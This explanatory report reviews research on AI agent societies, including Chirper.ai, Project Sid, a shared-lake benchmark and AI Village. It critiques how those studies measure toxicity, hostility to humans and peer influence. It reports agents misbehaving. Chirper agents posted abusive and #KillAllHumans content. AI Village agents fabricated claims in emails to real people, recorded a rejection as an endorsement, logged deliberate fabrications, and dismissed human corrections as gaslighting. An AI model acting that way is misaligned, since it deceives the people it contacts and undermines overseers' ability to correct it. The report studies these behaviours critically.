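Meanwhile, posts drifted away from the backstories. One of Hashemi and Macy's measures was the share of words in a post that also occurred in the agent's backstory. This share was highest in an agent's first days and then fell, even though the scaffold included the backstory in every prompt. Li, Yang and Zhao had observed the early phase, when 58% of posts shared at least one keyword with the agent's self-description, compared with 10% for human accounts on Twitter. Yellowstone Park also became one of the site's most popular topics, although it was not a major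 theme of the backstories.

Despite the drift, Zhu and colleagues found that agents' posts still reflected the ages, jobs, education and locations in their creators' descriptions. Hashemi and Macy trained a classifier to predict whether an agent leaned liberal or conservative. Using the backstory alone, it achieved an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 64 out of 100. Adding the neighbours' posts and opinions raised the score to 69. This increase could mean that neighbours influenced the agents, or that agents had chosen like-minded neighbours to begin with.

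Agents had only a weak tendency to follow others who shared their political leaning. Hashemi and Macy measured assortativity, which is 0 when links are unrelated to a trait and 1 when every link joins accounts that share it. For political leaning it was 0.13, compared with 0.58 in a human network. They also report that agents' follows were more politically one-sided than people's. That may only reflect the mix of agents on the site. Of the 1,988 with a clear leaning, 1,678 were liberal, so even an agent that followed others at random would have followed mostly liberals.

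The site changed models during the year, which could also explain the convergence. If a new model gave all agents a more uniform style, connected agents would have become more similar without influencing each other, and so would unconnected ones. Hashemi and Macy show the rise in similarity for connected agents but do not compare it with the trend for unconnected agents over the same months. They also found that a commercial detector recognised the posts as AI-written more easily as time went on. They attribute this to agents reinforcing each other's style, but a change of model would explain it just as well. They call their work "descriptive rather than causal".

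Fadaei and colleagues went further in separating the two by studying gendered language. They had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, score each agent's posts every week from 0 (stereotypically masculine) to 100 (stereotypically feminine). Individual agents' scores rose and fell, but in every week agents tended to follow others with similar scores, far more than in networks with randomly rewired links. Shared subject matter may explain some of this, since GPT-4o-mini treated topics such as adventure and competition as masculine.

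To measure homophily, Fadaei and colleagues estimated how a gap in scores between two agents affected the chance of a new follow. In the first eight weeks, a gap one standard deviation larger lowered the odds by 17.5%. The effect disappeared in weeks 9 to 16, from late June to late August 2023, and in weeks 17 to 32 agents were slightly more likely to follow others with different scores. They think similarity mattered less as the network filled up, but the site also changed models during weeks 9 to 16.

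For influence, they modelled the change in each agent's score from one week to the next:

change = φ × own score last week + γ × followees' average score last week + agent effect + week effect + error

The agent effect accounts for each agent's stable habits. The week effect accounts for anything that shifts all agents equally, as a change of model might, so this is a stronger test than Hashemi and Macy's. With both included, γ (gamma) measures how far agents moved toward those they followed. It was close to zero for most of the year but positive between December 2023 and March 2024. In the last eight weeks of that period, γ was 0.05, so when the average score of the agents it followed was one standard deviation higher, an agent's weekly change was 0.05 standard deviations higher.

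An agent and its followees can also influence each other, which would distort this estimate. Fadaei and colleagues therefore used the scores of the followees' own followees, leaving out any that the agent followed directly. This raised the estimate to 0.25. The method assumes that these more distant agents affect the first agent only through its followees. That is doubtful on Chirper.ai because an agent's feed, at least in its early form, also included popular and random posts from agents it did not follow.

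A log of the feeds would have allowed a better test, because chance decided part of what every agent read. Researchers could have compared agents that happened to see a particular kind of post, such as hostile posts, with similar agents that didn't. A difference in what they wrote next would have been good evidence of influence. None of the five studies reports using such a log. Their data include what agents posted and whom they followed, but not what they had just read.

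## What Chirper.ai's agents wrote about humans

Chirper.ai's agents often discussed humans as a group, unlike Smallville's residents, who played human villagers. Hashemi and Macy ran a topic model, which sorts texts by subject, on the agents' 7 million posts, and humans ranked seventh among the 89 topics it produced. When they ran it on the toxic posts alone, humans and AI formed one of the most prominent topics, along with sports, music, games, the arts and gender.

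Hashemi and Macy also used a classifier trained on tweets to score the emotions in each post. Posts about humans scored 25.5% lower on joy than posts in general, and slightly higher on anger (5%), disgust (3.1%) and fear (2.9%). But they scored 12.5% higher on optimism. Hashemi and Macy interpret the lower joy and higher anger, disgust and fear as a sign of negative feeling toward humans among the agents that wrote about them.

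Posts about humans were gloomier on average than posts overall, which is weak evidence of hostility. Much of Chirper.ai was chatter about cats, food and music, and most serious subjects would seem joyless by comparison. The classifier also didn't identify the target of an emotion, so an agent furious with other agents for threatening humans would have raised the anger score.

### Stance scores

To measure opinions of humans more directly, Hashemi and Macy gave the posts about humans to GPT-4o mini. They asked it whether each author's opinion of humans was positive, negative, neutral or "irrelevant", meaning that the post expressed no discernible opinion. They discarded the irrelevant posts and scored the others +1, −1 or 0. An agent's stance score is the average over its remaining posts:

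stance score = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₜ) ÷ t

S₁ is the score of the agent's first post about humans, and t is the number of such posts. An agent with six positive posts, three negative and one neutral would get (6 − 3) ÷ 10 = 0.3.

The stance scores formed two clusters, one near −1 and one near +1. Hashemi and Macy conclude that the agents were polarised in their views of humans. However, agents that never wrote about humans have no score, so the clusters describe only those that expressed an opinion. Hashemi and Macy don't report how many did, so even if the clusters were equal in size, the agents hostile to humans could have been half of the site or 2% of it.

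Agents with few posts also tend to have extreme scores. If an agent has no settled view and each post is equally likely to be positive or negative, an agent with one post will always score −1 or +1. An agent with two posts will do so half the time, with three a quarter of the time, and with ten only 0.2% of the time. Hashemi and Macy included only agents with at least five political posts in their network analysis of political leaning, but they mention no minimum for posts about humans. Some agents in the two clusters may have mentioned humans only once.

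Chance can't explain everything, though, because an agent's backstory predicted fairly well whether its score was positive or negative.

A negative opinion is also a much broader category than an anti-human statement. A post complaining that humans pollute the oceans would probably count as negative, and a joke about robot overlords might too. Two graduate students helped label the political posts, but the paper does not describe any human check of the stance labels.

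### #KillAllHumans and #AIRights

Hashemi and Macy traced two hashtags through the network. #KillAllHumans first appeared in May 2023, in posts about a fictional "Human Extinction Celebration", and 91 agents took part. #AIRights appeared in April 2023, within about a week of the site's launch, and involved 1,833 agents. Its posts called for equality between AI and humans and described their relationship as symbiotic.

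About 0.3% of the 32,000 agents used #KillAllHumans and 5.7% used #AIRights, a ratio of roughly 1 to 20. A demand for equal rights can be friendly or resentful, so this ratio does not compare hostile agents with friendly ones.

The first agent to use #AIRights was also better connected than the first to use #KillAllHumans. It had 71 followers and followed 74 others, when the average was about 38. The first to use #KillAllHumans had nine followers and followed 12. Hashemi and Macy suggest that #AIRights spread widely because it started from a central account, while #KillAllHumans stayed local because it started at the edge of the network.

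This is plausible, but it rests on one account per hashtag. The gap also looks smaller on the other measure, closeness centrality, which is higher for accounts that can reach the rest of the network in fewer steps. The #AIRights account was about 0.9 standard deviations above the mean and the #KillAllHumans account 0.5 below it, neither of which is unusual. Account age may also matter, because an account from the site's first week had more time to collect followers. #AIRights may have appealed to more agents regardless of which account started it.

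Use of both hashtags peaked in July 2023 and March 2024. The switch to open-source models, which Fadaei and colleagues date to around July, may have contributed to the first peak, but it didn't introduce either hashtag. A general rise in posting could also have increased the use of both at the same time.

Hashemi and Macy count #KillAllHumans among the topics that agents came up with themselves. But the slogan was already a catchphrase of Bender, a robot in the cartoon *Futurama*, so a model could easily have picked it up from its training text. Some of the 91 agents may have been repeating a joke.

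The 0.3% is still best treated as a lower bound on the share of hostile agents, because an agent can call for the end of humanity without using a hashtag. For a later experiment, Hashemi and Macy randomly selected 1,000 agents with negative stance scores, so at least 1,000 agents had such scores. That is 3.1% of all agents, or 11 times the number that used #KillAllHumans. Many of these agents may only have been critical of humans, and a few of the 91 that used the hashtag may have been objecting to it. The true share of hostile agents could be well above 0.3%, but we can't tell from these data how far above.

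The share of agents is also a poor guide to how often the slogan appeared. #KillAllHumans was one of the most common hashtags in posts about humans and the main one in the toxic posts about them. Only 91 agents were involved, so some of them probably used it repeatedly.

### How much abuse there was

Zhu and colleagues measured abuse on Chirper.ai and compared it with Mastodon. They ran every post and comment through two automated services, Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's Moderation API, and counted a text as abusive if it scored above 0.5 in any of 12 categories. The table gives the share of posts and comments in the five most common categories.

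| Category | Chirper.ai | Mastodon, humans | Mastodon, bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Profanity | 0.8% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Toxicity | 1.3% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Harassment | 1.5% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Violence | 0.8% | 1.6% | 2.0% |

Chirper.ai's agents were less abusive than Mastodon's human users in all five categories, but more abusive than Mastodon's bots in every category except violence. These figures don't separate abuse of humans as a group from abuse of another agent, a sports team or a politician.

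Li and colleagues examined the abuse in more detail. Their dataset, Masquerade-23, covers April to June 2023, when the site ran on ChatGPT. They scored posts and comments with Perspective API, checked the Chinese ones with a second classifier, and settled large disagreements by hand. More than 97% of the content was non-toxic. They classed 38.5% of the toxic behaviour as sexual harassment, 21.4% as threats, 13.7% as trolling (deliberate provocation) and 6.3% as identity hate.

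The identity hate included racist and Nazi posts, so it targeted particular groups of people. An agent that writes such posts is imitating a human bigot. This is hostile to humans in a sense, but it differs from a machine declaring humanity obsolete, for which Li and colleagues have no category. They also saw some agents write comments condemning abusive posts.

### Why "31% of agents" says little

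Hashemi and Macy report that 31% of agents (9,813) wrote at least one post that Perspective API scored above 0.5 for toxicity. This share is much higher than the rates in the table, but agents averaged about 219 posts each, and a single toxic post was enough for an agent to be counted.

Suppose every agent wrote 219 posts, and each post had the same small chance p of being toxic. The share of agents with at least one toxic post would be:

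share = 1 − (1 − p)²¹⁹

This equals 31% when p is only about 0.17%, or one post in 590. At the 1.3% toxicity rate that Zhu and colleagues found, the share would be 94%. The actual share was much lower, which suggests that some agents were toxic far more often than others. Agents that posted very little and differences between the two datasets may also explain some of the gap.

*Harm in AI-Driven Societies* (Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara, 2026) shows the same effect in comments. It analyses the roughly 8 million English posts and comments in a set of 10.4 million from about 75,000 agents. The probability that an agent had written at least one toxic comment rose with the number of posts it had commented on, whether or not those posts were toxic, and reached 1 beyond 150 posts.

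The share also depends on where researchers draw the line:

| Study | An agent counts as toxic or abusive if | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | it has "ever published toxic content" | under 1% |
| Zhu and colleagues | at least 20% of its posts and comments are abusive (active agents only) | 3.4% |
| Hashemi and Macy | at least one post scores above 0.5 | 31% |
| Zhu and colleagues | at least one post or comment is abusive (agents with non-abusive descriptions only) | 31% |
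| Coppolillo and colleagues | at least one comment scores above the 90th percentile for the site | 61% |

The two 31% figures match by coincidence, since they describe different agents and different kinds of content. The 61% figure depends on a relative threshold, the 90th percentile. A tenth of all content scores above it by definition, so even a very polite site would have "toxic" content. Coppolillo and colleagues say their findings also hold with a fixed threshold of 0.5, but they don't give the share of agents for that threshold.

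Li and colleagues' figure of under 1% is hard to reconcile with the other figures. They define an account's toxicity as the average score of everything it published, and the figure probably refers to that average. An agent could then post several toxic messages and still count as benign.

The definition of abuse also affects whether it looks concentrated in a few agents. Li and colleagues attributed almost all the trolling to a few agents, while Hashemi and Macy found that most toxic posts came from many moderately toxic agents. These findings are compatible because trolling was only about a seventh of the toxic behaviour, and Hashemi and Macy's data continue until May 2024.

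Toxic agents didn't form a separate camp either. Hashemi and Macy again measured assortativity, the tendency of similar agents to link to each other, as they had for political leaning. It was 0.064 for toxicity, compared with 0.125 and 0.150 in two human networks. When they counted only agents with at least four toxic posts as toxic, it rose to 0.100, compared with 0.200 and 0.228 for humans. At that stricter threshold, however, their other measures show more links between toxic and non-toxic agents than chance would produce, which is hard to reconcile with positive assortativity.

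Zhu and colleagues found that agents with at least 20% abusive content had more followers on average than the rest (32.6 compared with 28.7), though they followed fewer accounts. The account that started #KillAllHumans, by contrast, was at the edge of the network.

### The role of the persona prompt

Zhu and colleagues ran the descriptions that users had written for their agents through the same two services as the posts. Of about 65,700 descriptions, 55,928 were non-abusive.

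Agents with non-abusive descriptions wrote 22% of the profanity, 30% of the toxic content, 33% of the violent content, 39% of the insults and 44% of the harassment. Of these agents, 17,340 (31%) wrote something abusive, and on average 4.87% of what those 17,340 wrote was abusive. Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents can depart from their creators' intentions.

The same figures show how much the descriptions mattered. Only about 15% of agents had abusive descriptions, but they wrote between 56% and 78% of the content in each category. On average, each of them wrote about seven times as much harassment and about 20 times as much profanity as each of the other agents.

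A description classed as "non-abusive" could still be hostile to humans. A user could politely describe an AI that considers humans inefficient and plans to replace them, and neither service would have much reason to flag it. Zhu and colleagues found 1,497 agents whose description was harmless but whose backstory, generated by the scaffold, was abusive, mostly because it was violent. Users may also have prompted some of the comments, because they could direct an agent to comment on a particular post.

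Coppolillo and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether agents that wrote toxic comments had descriptions instructing them to be toxic. About 68% did not. The test used a broad definition of toxicity that included conspiracy theories and suicidal thoughts, and most of the descriptions it flagged were sexual. Neither study checked whether descriptions called for hostility toward humans.

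Hashemi and Macy come closest to testing that. They trained a classifier to distinguish 1,000 agents with positive stance scores toward humans from 1,000 with negative scores. Each row of the table adds something to the backstory.

| Information given to the classifier | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Backstory | 83.1% | 80.1 |
| Backstory and neighbours' posts | 84.1% | 81.4 |
| Backstory and neighbours' opinions of humans | 85.3% | 83.3 |
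| Backstory and both | 85.3% | 83.3 |

Guessing would have been right half the time, and the backstory alone accounted for nearly all of the improvement on that. Hashemi and Macy emphasise that the backstory alone performed worst and that social interactions are critical for understanding these agents, but the information about neighbours corrected the prediction for only four or five of the 200 agents in the test set. Even that gain could reflect homophily rather than influence.

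Backstories predicted agents' opinions of humans much better than they predicted political leaning, for which the F1 score was 64. One likely reason is that many users created characters that were openly AIs, and AI was among the five most common topics in the backstories. Describing a character as a rebellious machine suggests how it sees humans, while a detail such as a love of French fries doesn't indicate its politics.

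The new topics, including #KillAllHumans, had the weakest connection to the topics of the backstories. This is only limited evidence that the hostility arose among the agents themselves, because the topic model sorted tens of thousands of backstories into just 46 topics, and 91 hostile ones would probably have been too few to form their own. Reading the backstories of those 91 agents would be a better test, but the paper doesn't report doing this.

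The 4,805 agents without backstories offer another way to separate the persona's effect from the model's. Their main topics were AI and technology, cats, food and music, followed by gaming, sustainability and travel. Hashemi and Macy don't list hostility toward humans among them. This fits the idea that anti-human posts came mostly from personas, but a list of popular topics would miss a few dozen hostile agents. Stance or toxicity scores for this group would have been much stronger evidence, but the paper doesn't give them.

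Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly to play a person with racist tendencies and write that person's posts. It refused, and other ways of asking failed too, yet the same model was writing racist posts on Chirper.ai. Li and colleagues found this bewildering because the site apparently used one prompt template for all its agents, and thousands of them were harmless. They couldn't see the prompts, but if every agent had the same template and model, the difference between the racist agents and the harmless ones probably lay in what users had written about their characters, or in what those characters had since read and posted.

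### Does abuse spread?

Zhu and colleagues found that, on average, 16.7% of the comments on an abusive post were abusive, compared with 2.0% on other posts. The abusive comments on abusive posts were also closer in meaning to the post, which suggests that agents were partly repeating what they had just read.

Still, only 34,300 of the 207,045 abusive comments (17%) were on abusive posts, because abusive posts were rare. Coppolillo and colleagues instead report that most toxic comments responded to toxic posts. They use a relative threshold and so count far more posts as toxic, which may explain the disagreement.

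Coppolillo and colleagues also tried to distinguish agents that react to toxicity from agents that start it. They calculated two rates for each agent:

induced rate = toxic comments on toxic posts ÷ toxic posts it commented on

spontaneous rate = toxic comments on non-toxic posts ÷ all its toxic comments

The two rates had a correlation of −0.81, so agents with a high induced rate tended to have a low spontaneous one. Coppolillo and colleagues interpret this as evidence of two types of agent, but part of the correlation follows from the definitions. An agent that never responds to toxic posts with toxic comments has an induced rate of 0. If it has written any toxic comments, they must all be on non-toxic posts, so its spontaneous rate is 1.

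The researchers could also predict with 87% accuracy whether an agent had ever written a toxic comment, using only the number of toxic posts it had commented on. Answering "yes" for every agent would have been 61% accurate. The researchers treat the classifier's accuracy as evidence that exposure is a risk factor. But an agent that comments a lot will comment on more toxic posts and also have more chances to write something toxic, so the classifier may mostly have identified the agents that comment most.

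Another problem with the studies is that agents chose which posts to comment on. An agent with an aggressive persona may have picked out aggressive posts, in which case the persona explains both the exposure and the response. Coppolillo and colleagues considered using the follower network to estimate what agents had read, but found no meaningful relationship between the network and what agents liked or commented on.

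An experiment outside Chirper.ai gives better evidence that exposure alone can affect what a model writes. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), researchers had models write political replies as particular social media users. The models rarely wrote toxic replies unless the prompt included toxic samples of the user's real comments. The researchers chose what the models read, so the models couldn't have sought out the toxic text. But the samples also served as a description of the character, so the experiment was partly a test of personas.

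The choice of model may have affected all of these results. Coppolillo and colleagues report that Nous-Capybara, an open-source model, wrote 48% of the content they collected, GPT-3.5 wrote 35%, and eight other models wrote the rest. They didn't compare toxicity between models, partly because the shares were so uneven. Nobody has published stance scores by model either, so it is unknown whether the agents' average opinion of humans changed when the site changed models.

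### Asking agents to consider harm

Hashemi and Macy also tested whether a small change to the prompt could make agents less willing to post toxic content. They split 500 agents that had posted such content into two equal groups with almost the same average toxicity. They showed each agent one of its own toxic posts and asked whether it would share the post again. For one group, they added a sentence before the question telling the agent to consider how its post could affect others' emotions.

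Agents in that group were 43% less willing to share the post again, a statistically significant difference. (The paper's introduction gives 42%.) Because the added sentence was the only planned difference between the groups, this is the strongest causal evidence in the Chirper.ai studies. It suggests that one line in the scaffold can change how an agent responds to its own abusive posts, even if its persona and model stay the same.

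Hashemi and Macy point out that they measured stated willingness, not what agents went on to post. The distinction matters because the added sentence hints at the desired answer, and models trained to follow instructions are good at picking up such hints. On the live site, an agent would write a new post in the middle of an argument, with its backstory and other agents' posts in the prompt, and nobody would ask whether the post was a good idea.

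The paper also leaves out the rates behind the 43%. If the figure is a relative reduction, it could mean a fall from 80% of agents to 46%, or from 8% to less than 5%. The test covered toxic posts of every kind, so the effect on anti-human posts is unknown. Calm arguments for replacing humanity, which would probably get low toxicity scores, may not have been in the sample.

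## Larger simulated societies and long-running agent groups, 2024 and 2025

In 2024 and 2025, researchers built simulated societies much larger than Smallville, as well as small ones to answer a single question, such as whether agents can share a lake without depleting it. They learned a good deal about how agents divide work, obey rules and pick up habits, but almost nothing about how agents regard humans, partly because most of the agents were playing humans. The exception is AI Village, a public project started in April 2025 in which agents from several companies work on real computers, generally know that they are AI systems, and send emails to real people.

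### Roles, taxes and a religion in Minecraft

In Project Sid, the company Altera put groups of between 10 and about 1,000 agents in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials, craft tools and build. The agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Altera's report, *Project Sid* (2024), describes a scaffold of ten modules that run at the same time, so that an agent can react quickly while it is still planning. The modules can contradict each other, as when the speech module has the agent promise a neighbour a pickaxe while the action module sends it exploring. Altera therefore added a central module that makes the main decisions from a filtered summary of the agent's situation and passes them to the others.

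Altera ran villages of 30 agents for 20 minutes to study the division of labour. All the agents had the same personality and the same goal, to survive and create an efficient village. Every 5 to 10 seconds the scaffold prompted the model for a new subgoal and showed it what the other agents were doing. The agents became farmers, miners, guards and blacksmiths, and mostly stayed in those roles. Without the module that tracked other agents, they all did similar things and kept switching roles. When Altera changed the one line that stated the goal, different roles appeared, with scouts and strategists in a military society and curators in an artistic village.

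Altera also gave 25 agents a constitution with a 20% tax, payable in goods at a community chest. They paid about 20%, although there were no police to enforce it. Three more agents campaigned for or against taxes, and halfway through the 20-minute run the taxpayers could vote to amend the law. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the rate fell to between 5% and 10%, and average payments fell to 9%. When Altera kept the law fixed regardless of the vote, payments stayed the same. The campaigners therefore changed behaviour through the law rather than by persuading agents to cheat. However, the scaffold sent every agent the constitution and a signal when tax was due, so obeying the law may have been much like following any other instruction.

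The biggest run that Altera analysed had 500 agents and lasted two and a half hours. (With more than 1,000, the game server was overloaded and some agents stopped responding at times.) Twenty of the 500 were priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion whose god is the Flying Spaghetti Monster, and their personas made them keen to convert others. The number of converts rose steadily. But Altera counted an agent as a convert as soon as it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", even if it was rejecting the religion, and never removed anyone from the list, so the total could not fall. Talk of the religion clearly spread, but we can't tell how many agents came to endorse it.

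Altera measured hostility between agents in groups of 50 with varied personalities, which ran for more than four hours. A model used each agent's notes to score that agent's feelings about the others from 0 (hate) to 10 (love). Agents with less likeable personas got lower scores, so the personas explain at least some of the dislike. The dislike was also mild on average. Altera's fitted line predicts a score of 4.3 for a character with the lowest possible likeability and 8.1 for one with the highest. This mildness may resemble the politeness of Smallville's agents, although averages can hide individual grudges.

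### Five agents and a lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested whether agents can share a resource without destroying it. They adapted Smallville's scaffold and had five agents, all on the same model, fish a lake that held 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately chose how much to catch. The agents then saw each other's catches and discussed them. The remaining fish doubled, up to a limit of 100 tons, but if fewer than five tons were left, the fish population collapsed. A run lasted at most 12 months. Two other scenarios, with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, used the same mathematics.

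If the lake holds h tons, the group can catch x tons without shrinking next month's stock as long as

2 × (h − x) ≥ h

so it can take up to half. With a full lake, that is 10 tons each. Suppose each agent takes 12 instead. The first month leaves 40 tons, which double to 80. The second leaves 20, which double to 40. In the third month the agents want 60 tons and the lake is empty.

The instructions favoured neither greed nor restraint. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, with 15 runs each across the three scenarios. These are some of the results:

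| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 months |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 months |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 months |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 months |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 months |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 1.1 months |

In this simulation, GPT-3.5 agents usually wiped out a shared resource in the first month, even though Smallville's polite residents ran on the same family of models. Polite conversation is therefore a poor guide to whether agents will avoid harming each other.

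Piatti and colleagues think the weaker models failed to foresee the consequences of their choices, so the harm doesn't seem to have come from ill will. In a separate test, they asked each model to choose a sustainable catch on its own, and accuracy on this test explained 92% of the variation in survival time between models. Survival time also rose by an average of four months when they added a sentence saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. They based the sentence on a familiar test in moral philosophy, "what if everybody did that?", but it also gave the amount, so it may have helped mainly because the agents no longer had to calculate it.

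Discussion also reduced overuse, which rose by 22% when Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions for the four most successful models. Most remarks were negotiation or information, and only about 1% were excuses or attempts to punish someone. The analysis left out agents that failed in the first month, and these may have quarrelled more.

Conflict was more visible when the researchers introduced it deliberately. They let four GPT-4o agents fish for three months, then added a fifth, told to maximise its own profit and not care about the others. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53.3% (eight runs) to 33.3% (five runs), a difference that could easily be chance. Catches also became much less equal, which is stronger evidence that the newcomer had an effect. In one run, the original four persuaded it to take less.

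### How a group picks up a habit

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how agents come to agree on an arbitrary convention. In each interaction of a simple game, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. In the scaffold, each agent saw its last five interactions but wasn't told that it belonged to a larger group.

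The groups usually had 24 agents, all running the same model. With three of the four models tested, all the agents in a group were using the same letter by about round 15. Llama 2, the oldest of three open models from Meta, was the slowest. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

The groups favoured some letters over others even when single agents did not. With only Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 agents with no history picked each about half the time. The bias appeared after they had failed to match their partners. After failing with M and then Q, an agent went back to M 85% of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, it went back to Q only 45% of the time. Over many interactions, these differences pushed whole groups toward M, a bias that testing agents one at a time with an empty memory would have missed.

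Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it took to overturn a settled convention. The share needed ranged from 2% of the group to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% was a single agent in a group of 48 running Llama 3. The comparison between models is a little unfair, because the Llama 3 agents also had shorter memories.

In principle, a habit of disparaging humans could take hold in the same way, without any agent showing it when tested alone. But the agents in the experiment earned points for matching meaningless letters. A model may already favour or resist an opinion about humans, so the thresholds can't be used to estimate how many hostile agents it would take to make a forum hostile.

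### Ten thousand simulated citizens

*AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025), from Tsinghua University, aimed for realism instead of simplicity. It simulated more than 10,000 residents of a city, with jobs, money, homes and friends. The scaffold gave each agent an age, an education and a personality, and tracked its emotions and needs, which influenced where it went and whom it talked to. In performance tests the agents ran on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model. Piao and colleagues report 5 million interactions in all, at an average of 500 per agent per day, which at full scale would be about one simulated day.

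AgentSociety uses a simulated city to study political polarisation, inflammatory messages, a universal basic income, a hurricane and urban sustainability, and reports that the outcomes resembled those of real-world studies. That resemblance is a success for a simulation of people, but it makes AgentSociety less useful as evidence about AI, because agents that spread an angry message the way people do are behaving as designed.

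The same problem affects the other simulations:

| System | Whom the agents played | Could they express hostility toward humans? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Sid | Minecraft villagers | Yes, in conversation | Roles, taxes, religious words, feelings toward other agents |
| Shared resources | Fishermen, shepherds, factory owners | Yes, in the monthly discussions | Catches, survival, types of remark |
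| Letter game | Unnamed players | No, they could only pick letters | Letters chosen |
| AgentSociety | City residents | Yes, in messages | Five social issues, none of them views of humans as a group |

None of these projects set out to count anti-human statements, so the lack of reported cases does not show that there were none. A count would also have been hard to interpret because most of the agents, as in Smallville, were playing people. Researchers could use AgentSociety's survey tool to ask all 10,000 simulated residents what they think of humanity, but the residents would answer as the people they were playing.

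### AI Village

The non-profit AI Digest started AI Village on 1 April 2025 with four agents, which ran for two hours every weekday. By the end of the year it had 11 agents running for four hours a day, and 19 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek had taken part. In 2026 it grew to 27 agents and eight hours a day, according to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Each agent has a computer with internet access, an email account and a place in a group chat.

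*How the AI Village works* (Binksmith, 2026) describes the scaffold. On each turn, the model gets a description of its situation and tools, its own notes, and recent events. It picks one action, such as clicking on something or sending a message, and the server carries it out and returns a new screenshot. After every 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to write down anything worth remembering, and these notes carry over from one goal to the next. Because the prompt describes the agent's real circumstances, the Village is more informative about the models themselves than simulations in which they play fictional characters.

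AI Digest's staff set the goals, which are mostly practical. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (2026) counts 16 in the first nine months. With help from viewers in the chat, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity and got 23 people to come to an event in a San Francisco park. After the chat was closed to humans, they made $200 selling merchandise and recruited 39 people for an experiment, but forgot to include a control condition.

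False beliefs spread easily. While the agents were organising the park event, an agent on OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. All the other agents came to believe it existed, partly because they were agreeable, and the group wasted more than eight hours on it. Researchers had not planted the list, as they had the news of Smallville's party.

#### Tone, lies and unwanted email

The Village's agents have plenty of reason to discuss humans and write freely, so they could express hostility. AI Digest has published two relevant counts, though neither measures hostility directly. *The AI Village in Numbers* (Tekofsky, 2025) used word lists to score the tone of 24 weeks of chat. Negative sentiment was below 6% for all 12 models, with Grok 4 the highest. Like a toxicity score, this figure doesn't show whether a negative message is about humans.

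AI Digest also checked 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for deception. It found 64 cases (0.06%) in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so, for example by reporting a fake web address. This is a minimum, because many false statements came with no sign of intent.

Some of those statements went to real people. During projects on poverty and games, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims about partnerships with charities or about how widely a game was used. Only dozens arrived, because the agents had also made up many of the addresses. The charity Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated rejection of a tool for checking eligibility for benefits. Kozobarich describes how the agents came to record this as an endorsement in their notes. They eventually told other organisations that Heifer's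 teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million people.

When AI Digest asked the agents for acts of kindness over the 2025 holidays, they sent thank-you emails that some recipients considered spam. One went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go (Downes, 2026). The agents now need staff approval before they contact anyone who has not written to them first. This protects people, but it also leaves fewer occasions for friction with strangers, so later records are not directly comparable with those from 2025.

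In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help" after two weeks of mistaking its own misplaced clicks for faulty software that had trapped it. The message was an appeal for humans to rescue it rather than a sign of rebellion.

#### Distrust of particular people

The closest thing to hostility toward humans in these accounts is distrust of specific people. Kozobarich reports that the agents once spent a day looking for a document they had hallucinated. When humans told them it did not exist, they took the correction as gaslighting. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 later wrote in a history of the Village that the agents had chosen to trust "their collective experience over official pronouncements".

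The agents made a mistake, confirmed it to each other and saved it in their notes, and the humans who corrected them then looked like liars to them. This happened without any hostile persona or prompt. Something similar happened in a game in which any agent might secretly be a saboteur. The group voted out an agent that had suffered a technical failure. After a staff member explained the failure, the others let the vote stand, and one recorded in its notes that the agent had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

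In August 2026 an agent on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, warned another on Claude Opus 4.6 about a human who kept asking it to transfer "mana", a play currency. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions* quotes the warning, in which the agent called the request a security matter and the 58th instance of a numbered pattern. An agent with an email account should be wary of strangers who ask for transfers. But a running tally in shared messages could also make agents more suspicious of one person, whether or not that person meant harm. None of these episodes involved a statement against humans as a group.

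Agents also came into conflict with each other. In the saboteur game, an agent on a DeepSeek model decided that the uneven spacing in GPT-5's code was a secret message, and the group voted GPT-5 out. The game's rules encouraged suspicion, as in the *Survivor* experiment. But DeepSeek also treated another agent harshly when no rule called for it. When a GPT agent was struggling to test a video game, DeepSeek made itself taskmaster and demanded a status update every 30 seconds, Shaastra reports.

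#### What might explain an agent's behaviour

A hostile message in the Village would be easier to trace than one on Chirper.ai, because AI Digest keeps the agents' notes, reasoning and chat, and opened the data to researchers in June 2026. In the first months, though, viewers could write in the chat, and some trolled the agents. Tekofsky says viewer access ended partway through the merchandise contest, with no humans in the chat from July 2025, while Binksmith says it lasted until August. A researcher who found an odd remark from that summer would have to check who had been talking to the agent. Later agents still read websites and emails written by people.

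Some agents may also have been unsure what was real. Early in 2025, a few occasionally mistook themselves for humans and planned to attend events in person. By the end of the year, agents more often assumed they were in a test, and Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning referred to the date "in this simulation". An agent that thinks it is being tested may behave better than usual, or may care less about people it believes are fictional.

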